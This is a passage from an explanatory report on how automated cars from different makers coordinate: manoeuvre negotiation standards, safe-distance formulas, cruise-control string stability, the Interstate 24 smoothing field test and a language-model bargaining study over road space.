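The European telecommunications standards body, ETSI, explored all four in a preparatory study, *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024). The study's example of an order is a police motorcyclist who tells one car to pull over and the cars around it to make room. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes roadside equipment that directs cars through a merge.

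The American standard for agreements between cars is J3186, SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023). ETSI was still working on its counterpart in January 2026, according to Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu in *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026). They tested ETSI's messages on a proving ground, where an automated prototype slowed to let another car in.

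The two designs are not yet interchangeable. ETSI's study describes a manoeuvre only as a path over time. In J3186, a car can also request a box-shaped piece of road, which it can define by the vehicles around it. ETSI and SAE plan to align their standards more closely.

### A merge with a lost message and a refusal

Suppose a broken-down truck blocks the right-hand lane of a motorway ahead of a hatchback. The hatchback needs to move into the middle lane, where a van from another maker is just behind it. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) built a complete version of the procedure on SAE's guidelines, and the timings below come from their paper, *When Cooperation Should End*.

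1. Both vehicles broadcast their planned paths at least once a second. The hatchback's software predicts the traffic for the next five seconds and calculates that it could change lanes if the van slowed a little.
2. The hatchback sends a request that identifies both vehicles and the manoeuvre, with a start and a finish time. It repeats the request every 0.1 seconds. The first two are lost, and the third arrives.
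3. The van's software accepts and sends a response, also every 0.1 seconds.
4. The hatchback answers with confirmations. When one arrives, the van brakes gently, at 2 m/s², for one second and then holds its new speed. Four seconds after it began to brake, it has opened about 7 metres of extra space.
5. The hatchback checks the gap with its own sensors and moves over. Both vehicles go back to broadcasting their plans.

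The van refuses by continuing to broadcast its ordinary plan. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022) describes an explicit version in its assessment of the J3186 draft, where each participant answers yes or no and a single no ends the negotiation for everyone. After either kind of refusal, ordinary traffic rules apply. The van has priority in its lane, so the hatchback has to slow down, stop behind the truck if necessary, and ask the next car.

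The hatchback also gives up if it has no acceptance after one second. By then it has sent about ten requests. If each had an independent 10% chance of getting lost, all ten would be lost only once in 10 billion attempts. But real losses cluster, because a truck that blocks one request will probably still be blocking the signal a tenth of a second later.

It is more awkward if the van's acceptance arrives but none of the hatchback's confirmations do, because the hatchback then treats the manoeuvre as agreed and the van does not. Extra messages cannot fully solve this problem. Halpern and Moses proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that agents cannot gain common knowledge, which Lewis required for a convention, over a channel that might lose any message. The procedure is still safe because the hatchback moves only once the gap is physically there. If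 the van receives no confirmation for a second, it returns to its ordinary broadcasts, and the hatchback drops the manoeuvre when it receives one of these.

Plans can also go out of date within seconds, so Molina-Masegosa and colleagues added a message that cancels an agreement as soon as the requesting car no longer needs to change lanes. In their simulated motorway traffic, this halved the average time vehicles spent in failed negotiations. Successful lane changes rose by only 5 to 7% in medium to heavy traffic, because many of the extra attempts were also cancelled.

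Sharing plans beforehand helped much more. In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) compared cars that assumed their neighbours would hold a constant speed with cars that knew their neighbours' plans. Knowing the plans raised the share of agreed lane changes that succeeded from 57% to 85% in lighter traffic and from 41% to 79% in denser traffic. These figures are close to best-case because the simulated cars predicted their neighbours' movements with the same rules that moved those neighbours, and no two negotiations could take place within 500 metres of each other. In an earlier article, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues found that the rules for limiting messages on a crowded radio channel can significantly affect coordination.

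### When two cars judge the situation differently

Traffic law decides most conflicts in ETSI's scheme. The car with lower priority has to change its plan, and it can ask the other car for help. If two cars have equal rights, for example when both want to enter the middle lane from opposite sides, the first to announce its plan gets the gap. Unlike the drone companies, cars have no shared directory to settle which was first. But the proposed message format includes the time a car generated the message, so two cars with accurate clocks could compare these times.

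A harder case is when one car detects a conflict and the other does not. In ETSI's example, a car is joining a motorway, and its software allows it to be less than one second from a collision, while the car already there requires more than one second. The joining car has lower priority and should adapt, but its software detects no conflict. ETSI's fallback is for every car to react, regardless of priority, typically by slowing down. This makes a crash less likely but doesn't settle which car goes first, because two cars that slow down equally will still be side by side.

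ETSI also suggests attaching a cost to each proposed path, from −1 for the car's ideal path to +1 for the path requiring the most effort it would make for another car. A van might then accept a small delay to spare the hatchback a full stop. However, each maker would calculate costs with its own formula, and ETSI acknowledges that two makers would score the same path differently. A maker could also inflate its cars' costs so that they never have to slow down for others, just as the operator of a robot fleet could exaggerate its delays.

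### A safe distance without messages

Most cars don't send their plans, so automated cars also need a way to keep clear of them. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that define careful driving. The best-known formula gives the minimum safe distance to the car ahead.

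RSS starts from a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes only gently. The rear car needs a gap of at least

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ (2*b*) − *u*² ÷ (2*B*)

where

- *d* is the minimum gap (zero if the result is negative)
- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car
- *t* is the rear car's response time
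- *a* is the most the rear car could accelerate during that time
- *b* is the gentlest braking the rear car will then apply
- *B* is the hardest braking the front car could apply.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which the rear car can also use to stop.

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.4 metres before it responds and reaches 21.5 m/s. It needs another 57.8 metres to stop, for a total of 68.2 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 43.2 metres. If a second maker uses the same formula but assumes that the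 front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the required gap falls to 34.8 metres.

| Hardest braking assumed | Front car stops in | Minimum gap | Gap in time | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25.0 m | 43.2 m | 2.2 s | about 1,500 |
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 34.8 m | 1.7 s | about 1,800 |

The last column assumes cars 5 metres long, each keeping exactly the minimum gap.

Neither maker has made an obvious mistake. The first allows for the car in front having excellent brakes on a dry road, and the second allows for how drivers ahead normally brake. If the front car did brake at 8 m/s², the second maker's car could still stop in time by braking at 4.7 m/s² instead of 4, which is easy on dry asphalt. But if the second maker's car merged 40 metres ahead of the first maker's car, having calculated that this left enough room, the first maker's car would calculate that the gap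 was too small and brake. ETSI expected this disagreement on motorway entrances.

RSS also includes the principle that right of way is given, not taken, so a car with priority must still avoid a crash if another car fails to yield. The principle does not determine who goes first when the law does not specify an order. Two cars that followed RSS on the narrow street in Austin would stop at a safe distance, and the formula would not require either of them to reverse.

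### What IEEE 2846 fixes

The engineering association IEEE addressed differing assumptions in *IEEE Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), or IEEE 2846. For common driving situations, the standard lists the behaviours of other road users that a maker's safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car ahead might brake and how long another driver might take to respond.

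IEEE 2846 gives makers a common list of assumptions but does not set their values or require RSS or any other formula. The maker that assumes 8 m/s² and the maker that assumes 6 can both comply, and a regulator could ask each for the same numbers and compare them. One reason to leave the values open is that wet roads, local driving habits and heavy trucks all change what is reasonable. But two compliant cars can still differ on whether a gap is safe.

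UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, sets minimum following distances for cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. At 60 km/h, they must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the car ahead. The formula gives 32.6 metres at that speed for the first maker and 26.8 for the second. Both makers' cars would comply, the second only just, so a legal minimum reduces the disagreement between them but doesn't end it.

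Regulation 157 also requires every maker's automated cars to avoid colliding with a slower car that cuts in, provided that car was visibly moving over and there is enough time before impact. The requirement applies when the time to impact in seconds is more than the closing speed in metres per second divided by 12, plus 0.35. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds.

### Booking a slot at an intersection

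A common authority could also control which cars enter an intersection. In *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004), Dresner and Stone proposed replacing traffic lights with a program that takes reservations, without which no car may enter. The program divides the intersection into a grid of small tiles. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time, speed and direction, and the program simulates its path across the grid. If every tile on the path is free when the car would need it, the program reserves those tiles. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car has to slow down and ask again.

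Reservations reduce delay because cars conflict only briefly. Suppose two 5-metre cars travel at 10 m/s on crossing paths that share one 3-metre tile. Each occupies the tile for 0.8 seconds, so the second car needs to arrive only about a second after the first, whereas a red light might hold it for half a minute. In Dresner and Stone's simulations, the reservation system performed 200 to 300 times better than traffic lights on their measure of delay, and almost as well as an overpass.

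These results assumed that every car was automated and kept to its booking. Sharon and Stone reported in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* (2017) that the original system offered little or no improvement over traffic lights unless at least 90% of cars were automated, and proposed a hybrid system that helps even when a much smaller share of cars is automated. Pedestrians and cyclists would also need time to cross, which would reduce the gain. As with drone flights, first come, first served favors whoever can book earliest, which here might be the car with the longest radio range.

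### Messages in plain language and decisions on record

Fixed message formats can carry only what a committee anticipated. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that cars should exchange ordinary sentences instead. A car could report in less than 100 bytes that it is slowing because a cyclist ahead looks unsteady, whereas the equivalent sensor data would take megabytes. Any car with a suitable language model could interpret the sentence, whatever its sensors or software.

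Natural-language messages are much smaller than raw camera images, which is a good reason not to share the images, but J2735 messages are small too. The better argument for natural language is its flexibility. For example, a boxed-in car could explain that it cannot reverse because another car is right behind it. But natural language also brings back the ambiguity that fixed formats were meant to remove. "I'll wait" could mean until the other car has passed or until somebody at the company gives instructions, and two makers' models might interpret it differently.

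*MIND-CAVs* (Mondal, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that cars coordinate through a roadside server. Each car sends the server its goal and a plan, and a model that processes text and images approves, revises or rejects the plan. A conventional program then checks the result and blocks any plan that would bring two cars too close. The server records the request, the decision and the reason. Such a record would have helped to explain the standoff in Austin.

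The design also has a complete order of priority. Emergency vehicles go first, then cars in the order they submitted their plans, and vehicle identifiers break any remaining ties. This last rule could be fair on the road because connected cars regularly change their radio identifiers to protect privacy. If the tie-break used those identifiers and cars drew them at random, no company could keep the favourable ones for its own fleet.

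The experimental support is weak so far. Mondal and colleagues simulated only two cars on an otherwise empty four-lane road, with ten runs for each setting. The clearest gain came in the test where the cars' goals conflicted least. One car had to cross three lanes while the other kept its lane, and the average time fell from 38.6 seconds without coordination to 29.1 with it. When both cars wanted to cross each other's path, the average fell from 44.7 seconds to 39.5, but the margins of error overlapped and the number of close approaches stayed the same.

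Delay is also a problem. Mondal and colleagues estimate that an approval takes 0.34 seconds and a revised plan takes 0.69 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 19 metres in 0.69 seconds, though the delay would hardly matter for two cars that had already stopped nose to nose.

### Why few cars can negotiate

As with the drones' flight plans, both sides have to take part. If one car in ten can negotiate, both cars can do so in only one chance meeting in a hundred. ETSI also warns that drivers of other cars may slip into a gap that a van has opened for a hatchback. Roadside equipment could help in the meantime. In one of ETSI's examples, a camera detects a car waiting to turn left, and a roadside unit asks an oncoming connected car to leave an opening, so the turning car doesn't need a radio.

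Cars also need a reason to trust the messages they receive. Senders sign their messages digitally, which shows that they hold a valid certificate but not that the content is true. Monteuuis and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm identified 16 possible attacks on the J3186 draft and rated eight high-risk. In one, an attacker negotiates separately with two cars and directs both to the same spot at the same time. In another, a single sender pretends to be several cars. A receiver can check a message against its own camera images or other cars' messages, but then it needs good sensors anyway.

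This supports many developers' existing view that a car must be safe without any messages. SAE says J3216 is not meant to suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. The view is sensible because a radio can fail and most road users will never carry one, but it also weakens the case for paying for the radio. A maker whose car is already safe on its own would gain only smoother merges, and only once enough rivals had bought the same equipment, so adopting the standard is itself a coordination problem.

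### Radio policy in the United States, Europe and China

Carmakers have also had to choose between two incompatible kinds of radio, one based on Wi-Fi and one on mobile-phone technology. Regulators could have given them a common choice to converge on, but they changed their decisions or chose differently from one another.

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission set aside 75 megahertz of spectrum for vehicle communication in 1999, and manufacturers developed the Wi-Fi-based system for it. In 2020 the commission gave 45 of the 75 megahertz to ordinary Wi-Fi and similar uses, and chose the cellular system for the rest. Its final rules of November 2024 gave users of the Wi-Fi-based system two years to leave the band. NHTSA proposed in 2017 that all new cars should carry radios and broadcast basic safety messages, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. The Department of Transportation's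 2024 deployment plan sets targets for roadside equipment, starting with a fifth of the National Highway System by 2028, but does not require manufacturers to install anything.

The European Union has kept more spectrum for transport and has not chosen between the two technologies. The European Commission formally asked the standards bodies to make cooperative systems work together, and had European radio regulators study a wider safety band. In 2019, member states blocked a Commission rule that would have favoured the Wi-Fi-based system. In 2020, the Commission extended the band to 60 megahertz and opened it to either technology. Volkswagen nevertheless built the Wi-Fi-based system into its eighth-generation Golf. The EU does not require other makers to do the same, so a Golf can exchange warnings with another Golf but not with a car that has the cellular radio.

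China chose the cellular system early. Its industry ministry reserved 20 megahertz for it in 2018, and in 2024 the government selected 20 pilot cities and city groups to connect vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud computers. China also has its own standard for coordinating manoeuvres, which Monteuuis and colleagues list alongside the American and European ones. The three standards serve the same purpose but have different specifications, so a manufacturer that sells in all three markets must support each one separately.

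The United Nations' vehicle regulations, which Europe, Japan and many other countries apply, do not require cars to negotiate by radio. Regulation 157 requires an automated car to detect its surroundings with its own sensors. The UN's later work on a broader regulation for automated driving centres on a safety case, in which each maker presents evidence that its own cars are safe.

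## Cruise controls of different makes in one line of traffic

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed a driver has set and slows the car when needed to keep a gap from the car ahead. It needs no radio messages, and carmakers already sell it on many ordinary models. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, note that these systems are built mainly for safety and comfort, with less attention to traffic flow.

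Cars in a single lane are already in order, so they don't have to settle who goes first. But each car reacts to the one ahead, so the way one make responds to braking affects every car further back. Makers guard the details of their systems, so an engineer at one company can't look up how another company's car will respond. Together, the cars can therefore cause a traffic jam even when none of them is in danger of a collision.

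### How a small slowdown grows

Suppose the first car in a line slows a little and then speeds up again. The second car reacts slightly late, so the gap between them shrinks. To restore the gap, the second car has to drive slower than the first for a while, so its speed dips further than the first car's did. The third car reacts to this deeper dip in the same way. Many cars back, the dip may be deep enough to stop a car, although nothing is blocking the road. This stop-and-go wave, or phantom jam, travels backwards along the road.

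A line of cars is string stable if speed disturbances shrink as they pass back from car to car, and string unstable if some of them grow.

In a common model of cruise control, the follower's acceleration is

*k*₁ × (gap error) + *k*₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The gap error is the actual gap minus the desired gap. The desired gap is a fixed standstill distance plus the distance the car travels in *T* seconds at its own speed. The constant *k*₁ sets how strongly the car corrects its gap, and *k*₂ sets how strongly it responds to a difference in speed.

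Let *u* be a small departure of the front car's speed from the line's steady speed, and *v* the follower's. The gap changes at the rate *u* − *v*. Differentiating the acceleration formula once and substituting this rate gives

*v*″ + (*k*₂ + *k*₁*T*)*v*′ + *k*₁*v* = *k*₂*u*′ + *k*₁*u*

where each prime marks a rate of change over time. Any small disturbance is a sum of regular waves, so it is enough to check one wave at a time. If the front car's speed swings at frequency *ω* (2π divided by the period), the follower's speed swings at the same frequency. The ratio of the follower's swing to the front car's, *G*, satisfies

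*G*² = (*k*₁² + *k*₂²*ω*²) ÷ [(*k*₁ − *ω*²)² + (*k*₂ + *k*₁*T*)²*ω*²]

The wave does not grow if the top of this fraction is no larger than the bottom. Multiplying out, cancelling the terms that appear on both sides and dividing by *ω*² leaves

*ω*² + *k*₁(*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* − 2) ≥ 0

For very slow waves *ω*² is close to zero, so this holds for every wave only if

*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2

With *k*₁ = 0.1, *k*₂ = 0.3 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the sum is 0.225 + 0.9 = 1.125, and the line is string unstable. The fastest-growing wave has a period of about 32 seconds and grows by about 8% per car. At that rate, a 1 m/s swing in the front car's speed more than doubles in ten cars. By the fortieth car it would reach 20 m/s, enough to stop that car in a line travelling at 72 km/h, although the model is no longer accurate for swings this large.

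A designer can fix this with a longer gap or a stronger response to speed differences. The table is for the same 32-second wave, with *k*₁ still at 0.1.

| Time gap *T* | *k*₂ | *k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* | Change per car | Size after ten cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0.3 | 1.125 | +8% | 2.1 times |
| 2.5 s | 0.3 | 2.125 | −6% | 0.5 times |
| 1.5 s | 0.6 | 2.025 | −3% | 0.7 times |

Both fixes leave little margin for the delay in real sensors. If the car measures the gap and the other car's speed half a second late, the sum must be at least 2.55 in the second row and 2.75 in the third for string stability, and neither car would meet that requirement.

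When different makes share a lane, their ratios multiply. If cars from the first two rows alternate, the wave grows by about 1% for every two cars. If only one car in five comes from the second row, the wave grows by about 27% for every five. A maker whose cars shrink waves can therefore partly make up for the others, but its customers still drive through waves that other makes create.

A car can keep a safe distance and still amplify slow waves. The more cautious maker in the earlier merging example needed a gap of 2.2 seconds to be sure of stopping in time, but with *k*₁ = 0.1 and *k*₂ = 0.3, a car that kept this gap would score only about 1.8.

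### Jams on a ring road

Human drivers also make these waves. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment in which about 20 drivers followed one another around a circle. Stop-and-go waves appeared even though the circle had no junctions, lane changes or bottlenecks, so the road layout could not have caused them.

American researchers repeated the experiment in Arizona in 2016, except that one of the 21 or 22 cars could control its own speed while a person steered it. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes a single-lane ring 260 metres around. The researchers told the other drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose.

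The automated car's target was the average speed of the traffic. It let a gap open when the car ahead accelerated, then used up that gap instead of braking when the car ahead slowed down. If the gap became too small, it slowed down. In the first experiment, the researchers set the target speed. In the second, a trained driver did the same job by hand, following instructions such as to average 14 miles per hour unless safety required a lower speed. In the third, the car estimated the average speed from its own last 38 seconds of driving, roughly one lap.

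| | Set speed, automatic | Set speed, trained driver | Own estimate, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 to 0.64 | 2.36 to 1.19 | 3.85 to 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 to 14.1 | 21.8 to 17.0 | 29.0 to 20.9 |
| Excessive braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 to 0.12 | 9.50 to 2.27 | 9.66 to 2.47 |
| Traffic flow (cars per hour) | 1,827 to 2,085 | 1,828 to 2,008 | 1,755 to 1,711 |

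Each pair of figures compares the period after waves had started with the best period under control, so the figures are favourable. The result also depended on the target speed. The wave nearly vanished at 7.5 m/s, but when the researchers raised the target to 8 m/s, the car went faster than the traffic, had to brake, and started a new wave.

The trained driver's results suggest that the driving method matters more than the automation. One driver who doesn't speed up to close every gap can smooth the traffic for 20 who do. The ring helps, however, because a wave passes through the same car on every lap, whereas on an open road it passes each car once and continues to the drivers behind.

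### Cruise controls that carmakers sell

Commercial cruise controls could have damped the waves without any special programming. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) tested seven 2018 models from two makes, from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. Each test car followed on cruise control while a lead car changed speed in set patterns. The researchers used more than 1,200 miles of driving to work out each car's *k*₁, *k*₂, time gap and sensor delay.

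All seven were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings. Putting the published values into the condition above gives sums between 0.30 and 0.89, less than half of what stability requires, even before allowing for delays of 0.15 to 0.99 seconds. The longest gap settings were about two seconds, so the main problem was a weak response to speed differences. The highest *k*₂ was 0.338, and most were much lower.

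The researchers checked the result on the road with seven identical cars, set to their shortest gap, following a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked more than the one ahead, so the 6 mph dip grew by an average of about 23% per car and reached 25 mph by the end of the line. The last car fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and left the driver to take over in the middle of the disturbance. In the researchers' simulation, this car had slowed only to about 33 mph, so their models may understate the instability.

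Makes and models also differed widely. In simulations, one SUV at its shortest setting could stay on cruise control through the disturbance only in lines of up to four vehicles, while the hybrid hatchback could do so in lines of up to 15.

These tests don't show that cruise control makes traffic worse than it is now. Gunter and colleagues caution that the systems might still amplify waves less than human drivers do, and they left that comparison for later work. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that a 2015 electric car was string unstable but could still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length. The eight-car test used only one model, so it doesn't measure what happens when makes mix. The cars are also now eight years old, and newer software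 may respond differently.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

From 14 to 18 November 2022, a research group called the CIRCLES Consortium took the idea from the ring to a motorway. Its 100 cars joined the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, on a stretch where 276 roadside cameras could track every vehicle. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) calls it the largest field test of traffic-smoothing automated vehicles as of 2023.

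The fleet contained three makes, but 97 of the cars were Nissan Rogues. The others were Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s. The test therefore shows that one system can run on different makes, but it provides little evidence of how traffic with an even mix of makes would behave.

Lee and colleagues describe two layers of control. A central program, the speed planner, estimated traffic conditions from a commercial data feed and the fleet's own reports. The feed was about three minutes old, while the fleet's reports arrived every second. The planner sent each car a target speed over the mobile network, and software in the car combined the target with whatever data its sensors provided. A car could therefore begin to slow gently before the jam was in view.

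Connecting this software to the cars took considerable work. The Toyotas accepted direct commands to accelerate or brake. The Nissans did not, so the researchers installed a small computer that electronically pressed the cruise-control buttons on the steering wheel. It could change the set speed and choose among time gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. According to Nice, Bunting and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control*, the equipment cost less than 3% of a car's retail price.

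The fleet drove 22,752 miles over five days. On the Friday, its cars made up 2.0 to 2.7% of the traffic between 7 and 9 am, or 2.7 to 3.6% in the three lanes they used. At most 58 cars were smoothing inbound traffic at once, because others were driving back for another run or had their controllers switched off. Nice and colleagues assessed whether the equipment worked at this scale, but not whether the control programs improved traffic.

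Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, did measure an effect for a single Toyota running its own control program on 16 November. In the Toyota's lane, the variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² among vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of it and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 metres behind, a fall of 52%. In a lane without an automated car, the traffic wave passed through unchecked.

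The effect was local, with oscillations reappearing about 600 metres behind the car. Variance was slightly higher over the full 1,400 metres behind the car than over the 1,400 metres ahead. The ring-road result was much stronger. Standard deviation fell by 81% there, which is a 96% fall in variance because variance is the square of standard deviation.

The main comparison covers a single wave, so chance may have played a part. The car also needed human help. A close cut-in or very hard braking ahead could switch the controller off, and the driver could engage it only above 20 mph. If it switched off below that speed, a researcher in the passenger seat monitored the program's target speeds and the driver tried to match them by hand. Still, the difference behind the car is large and appears where the theory predicts it, so it is good evidence that one car can damp a wave in real traffic for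 a few hundred metres.

### Learned controllers and the share of cars they need

Most of the cars ran programs developed through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. Much of this work began with Flow, a software package from Alexandre Bayen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Flow connects traffic simulators to reinforcement-learning programs. Lee and colleagues report that the Berkeley team used Flow to train a controller that reproduced the Arizona result without being given the method, and then to study motorway and city traffic.

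The researchers used a simpler simulation for Interstate 24. They recorded 8.8 hours of driving on the road, replayed it as the first car in a single lane, and placed the learning car behind it, followed by simulated human drivers. The learning car's score fell when it accelerated or braked sharply, departed from the planner's target speed, or let its gap become too short or too long. The score also fell as the simulated cars' average fuel use rose, so training rewarded the controller for helping the drivers behind. A carmaker training a controller only for its own customers would have no reason to count other cars' fuel use.

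*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes such a controller, trained on the recorded driving and given information about traffic further ahead. When 4% of the simulated cars used it, fuel consumption fell by more than 15% on the recordings with many stop-and-go waves.

Three kinds of evidence point to a share of a few percent. On the ring, the automated car was one of 21 or 22, or just under 5%. In the motorway simulation, the share was 4%. The Toyota's measured reach of 600 metres gives a roughly similar figure. If cars in slow traffic are 20 metres apart, that length of one lane holds 30 cars, so the share is one in 30, or 3.3%. But the controlled cars would have to be evenly spaced, and ordinary sales would scatter them at random.

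The simulated share is less certain than it looks. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out that popular traffic simulators model human drivers with simple rules that poorly reproduce how much real drivers vary and adapt. The Interstate 24 simulation used one of these rules for the cars behind, with settings chosen so that waves would grow. It also had a single lane, so no car could cut in.

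Fuel savings depend heavily on the traffic too. *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (2025) simulated a line of ten vehicles and reduced oscillations by up to 47% but fuel use by less than 3%. The ring-road saving of more than 40% came from cars that had been stopping and starting almost continuously.

### Field studies since the test

*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses later recordings from the same Interstate 24 cameras, covering nine weeks of weekday morning traffic between May and July 2024. The researchers simulated a car setting off every four seconds and driving at the recorded speeds, which produced more than 500,000 journeys with realistic stops and starts. This gives a much broader sample of waves than one week of test drives, but the study can only estimate how much smoothing might reduce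 emissions because no controlled cars were changing the traffic.

Another approach changes the speed limit instead of the cars. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a system on the same motorway in which learned controllers set the limits shown on electronic signs. The limits apply to every driver, whatever make of car they have, so the road authority does not have to wait for manufacturers to agree. But the signs stand at fixed points and are expensive to install, as Stern and colleagues noted of such systems in general, and drivers can ignore them.

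### Who benefits from a longer gap

A driver who leaves a longer gap gives most of the benefit to other people. One of the project's leaders presented this as a selling point in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), saying that the benefits "apply to all vehicles on the road, not just the automated vehicles". This is a problem for a company deciding what to sell, because the buyer pays for the system and leaves the gap while the drivers behind save the fuel.

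Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a longer gap. At 72 km/h, lengthening the time gap from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds adds 20 metres, enough room for another car. If a driver moves in and follows the car ahead at 1.2 seconds, the cautious car eventually drops back by about 1.5 seconds, including the time it takes to cover the new car's length. Ten cut-ins would delay it by only 15 seconds, but many people would dislike being overtaken ten times and could choose the shortest setting or turn the system off. Each cut-in may also start a new disturbance.

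The Nashville researchers had to allow for this. *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California*, from the state's transportation department (Caltrans), describes a good controller as one that balances obeying the speed planner against the risk of falling too far behind in traffic. The Nissans' software also kept the set speed from dropping more than 15 mph below the car's recent speed, partly to keep the driving socially acceptable.

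A coordination convention would not be enough on a motorway, because a driver who expects everybody else to leave long gaps may still prefer a short one. On the one-lane street, by contrast, a driver who expects the other to go is better off waiting. In the terms used earlier, the motorway problem is closer to conflict than to miscoordination, and telling each maker what the others do would not remove it.

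Requiring every car to leave a long gap would reduce the lane's capacity. At a steady 72 km/h, ignoring the standstill distance, a lane of 5-metre cars can carry about 2,060 cars an hour at 1.5-second gaps but only 1,310 at 2.5 seconds. Smoothing the traffic can offset some of this loss, since stop-and-go traffic never reaches the steady figure. Flow on the Arizona ring rose by 14% in the best run. But it is better to have a few cars absorb the waves, or to make every car respond more strongly to speed differences at the gap it already keeps.

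A regulator could require the second option by testing whether a car amplifies a standard disturbance, much as Gunter and colleagues did. Such a string-stability test would leave each maker free to choose its own software, and no maker would lose customers to a rival with shorter gaps. A minimum gap alone would not be enough, because the 1.6 seconds that UN Regulation 157 requires at 60 km/h would give a sum of only about 1.2 with the *k*₁ and *k*₂ of the first example.

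### Language models bargaining over the road

*Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, November 2026) treats the division of road space as a negotiation. One copy of Gemma 3 12B, a small open language model, represented all automated vehicles, and another represented all human-driven ones. In each of up to five rounds, both models requested a share of the road. They had a deal if the two shares added up to no more than 100%. If they never agreed, each side received a share in proportion to its traffic.

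The researchers ran 1,080 trials with different traffic mixes, instructions and background knowledge. When the models had information about traffic flow and safety, agreement depended strongly on their instructions.

| Instructions | Trials that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both sides aggressive | 32% |
| Only the human-driven side fair | 55% |
| Only the automated side fair | 84% |
| Both sides fair | 99% |

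Two fair-minded models almost always agreed, but they sometimes conceded too much, and their deals used enough of the road to meet the researchers' standard for efficiency in only 73% of trials. Two aggressive models had the most trouble when both sides had equal traffic, which leaves neither side with an obvious claim to the larger share. They agreed in only one of 15 such trials, compared with 42 of 120 when one side had more traffic, though 15 trials are too few to give a reliable rate.

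Traffic information did not always increase agreement. When only the human-driven side had instructions to be fair, removing the information raised agreement from 55% to 70%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it gave this side safety reasons to claim more space, such as slower human reactions.

The study shows how instructions affect bargaining between two copies of one small model. It does not predict how Nissan and Toyota would negotiate. Failing to agree also did little harm to either side, because both still received a proportional share. Each model represented a whole population of vehicles, so the results don't show how long a gap one car should leave or what it should do when another driver cuts in.

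## Reinforcement-learning agents paired with strangers in simple games

Agents that train together by reinforcement learning develop a coordination convention by trial and error, without anybody writing one for them. In self-play, training reinforces any pattern that earns the team a high score, even one that no outsider would guess. Such a pattern may fail with another company's agents.

Researchers study this problem in simple games, where they can train dozens of agents separately and test every pairing.

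### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), by Hu, Lerer and colleagues at Facebook AI Research, describes the problem with a game for two players and ten levers. Each player pulls one lever without knowing the other's choice. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth; otherwise they score nothing.

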